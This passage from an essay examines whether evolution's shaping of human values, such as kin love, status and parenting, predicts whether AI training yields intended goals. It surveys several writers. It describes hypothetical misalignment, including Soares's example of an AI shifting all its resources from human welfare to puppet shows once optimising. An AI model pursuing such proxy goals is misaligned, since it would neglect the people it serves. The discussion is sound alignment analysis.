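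Hanson also objects that the book's argument would apply to human descendants. They too will change through selection and culture, so by the same reasoning their values would be worthless to us and they would kill anyone weaker. A commenter replied that most ways of putting iron together do not make an engine, but engineers who want a working engine can still improve one. On this view, good values last if people who hold them deliberately create others who hold them. Parents try to do this when they bring up children, though a child's brain is already much like theirs.

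*The Evolution Argument Sucks* takes the case for a link with fitness further, arguing that humans are partly "aligned" with spreading their genes because most people want a future with many people like themselves. But this desire is much weaker than a desire to spread one's own genes, because a stranger's children would satisfy it almost as well as one's own.

### Whether a near miss is good enough

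If human love of kin is close to what selection favoured, an AI's values might be close to what its developers wanted, which may or may not be good enough.

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that the human case is a success. He estimates that there are more than 10,000 times as many humans as one would expect of a typical great ape. If intelligence usually broke the link between motives and reproduction, he would also expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had stopped reproducing. He regards contraception as a detail, and thinks the old nobility's concern with bloodlines suggests that some people consciously pursued something like fitness.

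Critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, which need not increase the population. For example, a gene for taking more than one's share from siblings can spread to everyone even though families then raise fewer children. Cannell answered that humans have not failed by any reasonable measure. But the number of people does not show what they want, and a nobleman who cared about his line could be content with one healthy heir. The missing ruins are also weak evidence, since humans are the only species known to have reached this stage.

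Another optimistic argument, from 2022, compares an AI's rewards to a mother's. Some birds feed a chick only if it shows certain simple signs, so a mother can neglect a healthy chick that lacks one, and a cuckoo can exploit the same response. A human mother responds to her baby's face, voice and smell, and later to a smile or to being told that everything is fine, and she keeps caring for the child if any one of these is lost. Perhaps having so many different rewards leads her to form a general concern for the child, and an AI rewarded for many different signs of human well-being would form a general concern for people.

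The case of the switched babies supports part of this. Serrano's love for Manon was robust enough to survive a DNA test showing that they were unrelated. But she loved the girl, and spreading her own genes was no part of her motive. Her case is encouraging if what developers want from an AI corresponds to the child, but it is an example of what Soares fears if what they want corresponds to the genes.

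Parental love is also too conditional for this proposal. Some mothers on the Alto held back from babies they expected to die, and people in many societies have killed newborns they could not raise. An AI that cared about people in this way might abandon those with poor prospects when resources were short.

Soares replies to the optimists that small mismatches grow once a powerful AI starts to optimise in earnest. Suppose an AI gives human welfare a weight of 95 and some by-product of its training, such as the sight of dancing puppets, a weight of 5. At first, the same resources produce either one unit of welfare or one unit of dancing, so the AI uses them all for welfare, and its developers are pleased. Then it invents a way to get 30 units of dancing from those resources. Using them for welfare is still worth 95, but using them for dancing is now worth 150, so the AI switches entirely to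 puppets, although its values have not changed.

Contraception similarly changed what people could choose. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, one speaker argues that parental love is less closely linked to fitness in industrial societies because people have more options for putting their loved ones' well-being first. For example, a couple can now give two children a long education instead of having six.

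But the puppet calculation assumes that the AI never has enough of anything. Parents eventually have enough children. If an AI's other desires could be satisfied in the same way, it could use its remaining resources to help people.

Soares does not think we should count on this. In a parable in the book's online supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an engineer points out that no amount would be enough for humans either. They would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilisations and never spare a galaxy for a creature that wanted titanium cubes. The AI in the parable then fills the galaxies with puppet shows that nobody watches. We cannot learn from studies of families whether training will produce desires that run out.

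Some optimists expect an AI to become fair and honest, as humans did, because others will treat it better if they can trust it. Soares calls this wishful thinking. Love of kin does little to support the optimists' view, because it evolved through shared ancestry, which people and AI systems do not have. But developers can reward an AI directly for helping people, so it does not need to be related to them.

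### Which goals, and how firmly people hold them

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger Dynomight splits the question of how well selection worked into two parts. The first is how well simpler goals, such as eating, finding a mate and raising children, together lead to reproduction. The second is how firmly people still pursue those goals in modern surroundings.

Strictly speaking, selection favours a goal only insofar as it leads to reproduction. Even so, Dynomight argues that if people firmly pursue a goal that selection never favoured for its own sake, then selecting for that goal directly should have worked at least as well. If people don't pursue it, the goal may not have mattered much.

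Dynomight scored seven such goals from 0 to 10, using admittedly made-up numbers. Status got 10, affiliation with friends and family got 6, and parenting got 7. The average was 8.2. Parenting scored fairly high because people freeze eggs, endure fertility treatment and go to great lengths to adopt, but it lost points because birth rates are falling. On this analysis, people are fairly well aligned to the simpler goals, but pursuing those goals no longer reliably leads to reproduction. Sperm donation is again the clearest example, because it satisfies none of the ordinary goals.

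An outcome can look like successful alignment if we choose the goal after seeing it. Modern people watch many short videos, but it would be silly to conclude that selection aligned them to do so. Dynomight compares this mistake to painting a target around an arrow. To avoid it, Dynomight considers only lasting goals that were strongly linked to reproduction in the past.

That rule leaves room for choice. The post describes the parenting goal as nurturing cute things, so a devoted dog owner would count as a success. If the goal were raising one's genetic children, the dog owner and the adoptive parent would both count as failures. The score of 7 therefore depends on how the goal is described as well as on how people behave.

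Hamilton's rule is a better target to measure human behavior against because Hamilton published it in 1964, before nearly all the studies of human families that test it. People's behavior fits the rule fairly well with siblings, nephews and cousins, but badly when the cues they use to recognize kin don't match genetic relatedness, as with maternal half-siblings or switched babies.

### Whether selection can instil an abstract goal

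Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, once took this to mean that selection could only make people want things close to what they can sense, such as sugar or a certain kind of body. Tyre now thinks social status is a counterexample. The signs of status differ enormously between cultures, yet people recognise the local ones and work for years to acquire them. People also seek prestige on internet forums where nobody sees their faces. Sexual attraction is different, because a man who learns that a beautiful woman is infertile finds her no less attractive.

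Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, replied that people can seek status without having a concept of it. A boy may want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of being a film star at dinner, without connecting the two. Byrnes thinks genes can build a brain that makes it rewarding for a person to believe that others like them, but not one that makes high inclusive fitness rewarding in the same way, partly because fitness can be observed only after the person is dead.

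Hindsight is only part of the explanation. In another discussion, a commenter pointed out that early humans could count their grandchildren, a very good proxy for fitness. The commenter liked the idea of a couple of grandchildren but found 100 less appealing than none. So selection did not produce a strong desire for as many grandchildren as possible, even though people could count them within their own lifetimes.

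People act flexibly out of love for kin, as they do in pursuit of status. A mother may learn about a rare disease or move to another country for her son's sake, and no simple sensory reward could specify those plans. But in Tyre's test about infertility, love of kin looks more like sexual attraction, because learning that a child is not genetically hers does not usually end a mother's love for it. That love begins with cues such as a newborn at the breast, which fits Byrnes's account, and the cues lead to a lasting concern for one person. Selection seems to have instilled a readiness to form such attachments, along with some interest in who is related to whom.

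### Concepts that an AI already has

Many people think an AI's knowledge makes the comparison with evolution misleading. Human babies are born without a concept of fitness, so selection could not simply attach a desire to it. A language model learns a great deal about kindness and human welfare from text before developers train it to behave well, so developers might be able to strengthen its concern for something it already understands.

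The usual reply is that knowing a concept is different from caring about it, since people who learn what inclusive fitness is still want ice cream. That is true, but people learned the concept long after their desires had evolved. Selection could have favoured a desire for fitness only if some people already had that desire and acted on it successfully, and if the tendency was heritable. AI training differs from evolution because it can begin with a model that already has the concept.

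Kinship partially tests whether a concept people already have can become part of a motive, because people had ideas such as "my mother's son" long before they had the concept of fitness. In the sibling studies, beliefs about relatedness predicted help but not aversion to incest, so the concept may have become part of only the motive to help. Culture also teaches people to help relatives, so this does not prove that selection connected the concept to that motive.

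*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that selection changes genes, which only guide how a brain develops, while training adjusts the AI itself. Selection is therefore more like choosing an AI's general design and hoping it develops the right goals, which no developer relies on. The post also argues that researchers now have better evidence than the analogy, because they can test how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations. In the same way, reports from the front are a better guide to the casualties of a current war than the average for past wars.

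One commenter on that post thought a more general argument holds without evolution. We can't tell from a model's good results in training what produces them, so they are a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere. Likewise, nobody could tell what the mother who gets up in the night wants by watching her only on ordinary nights.
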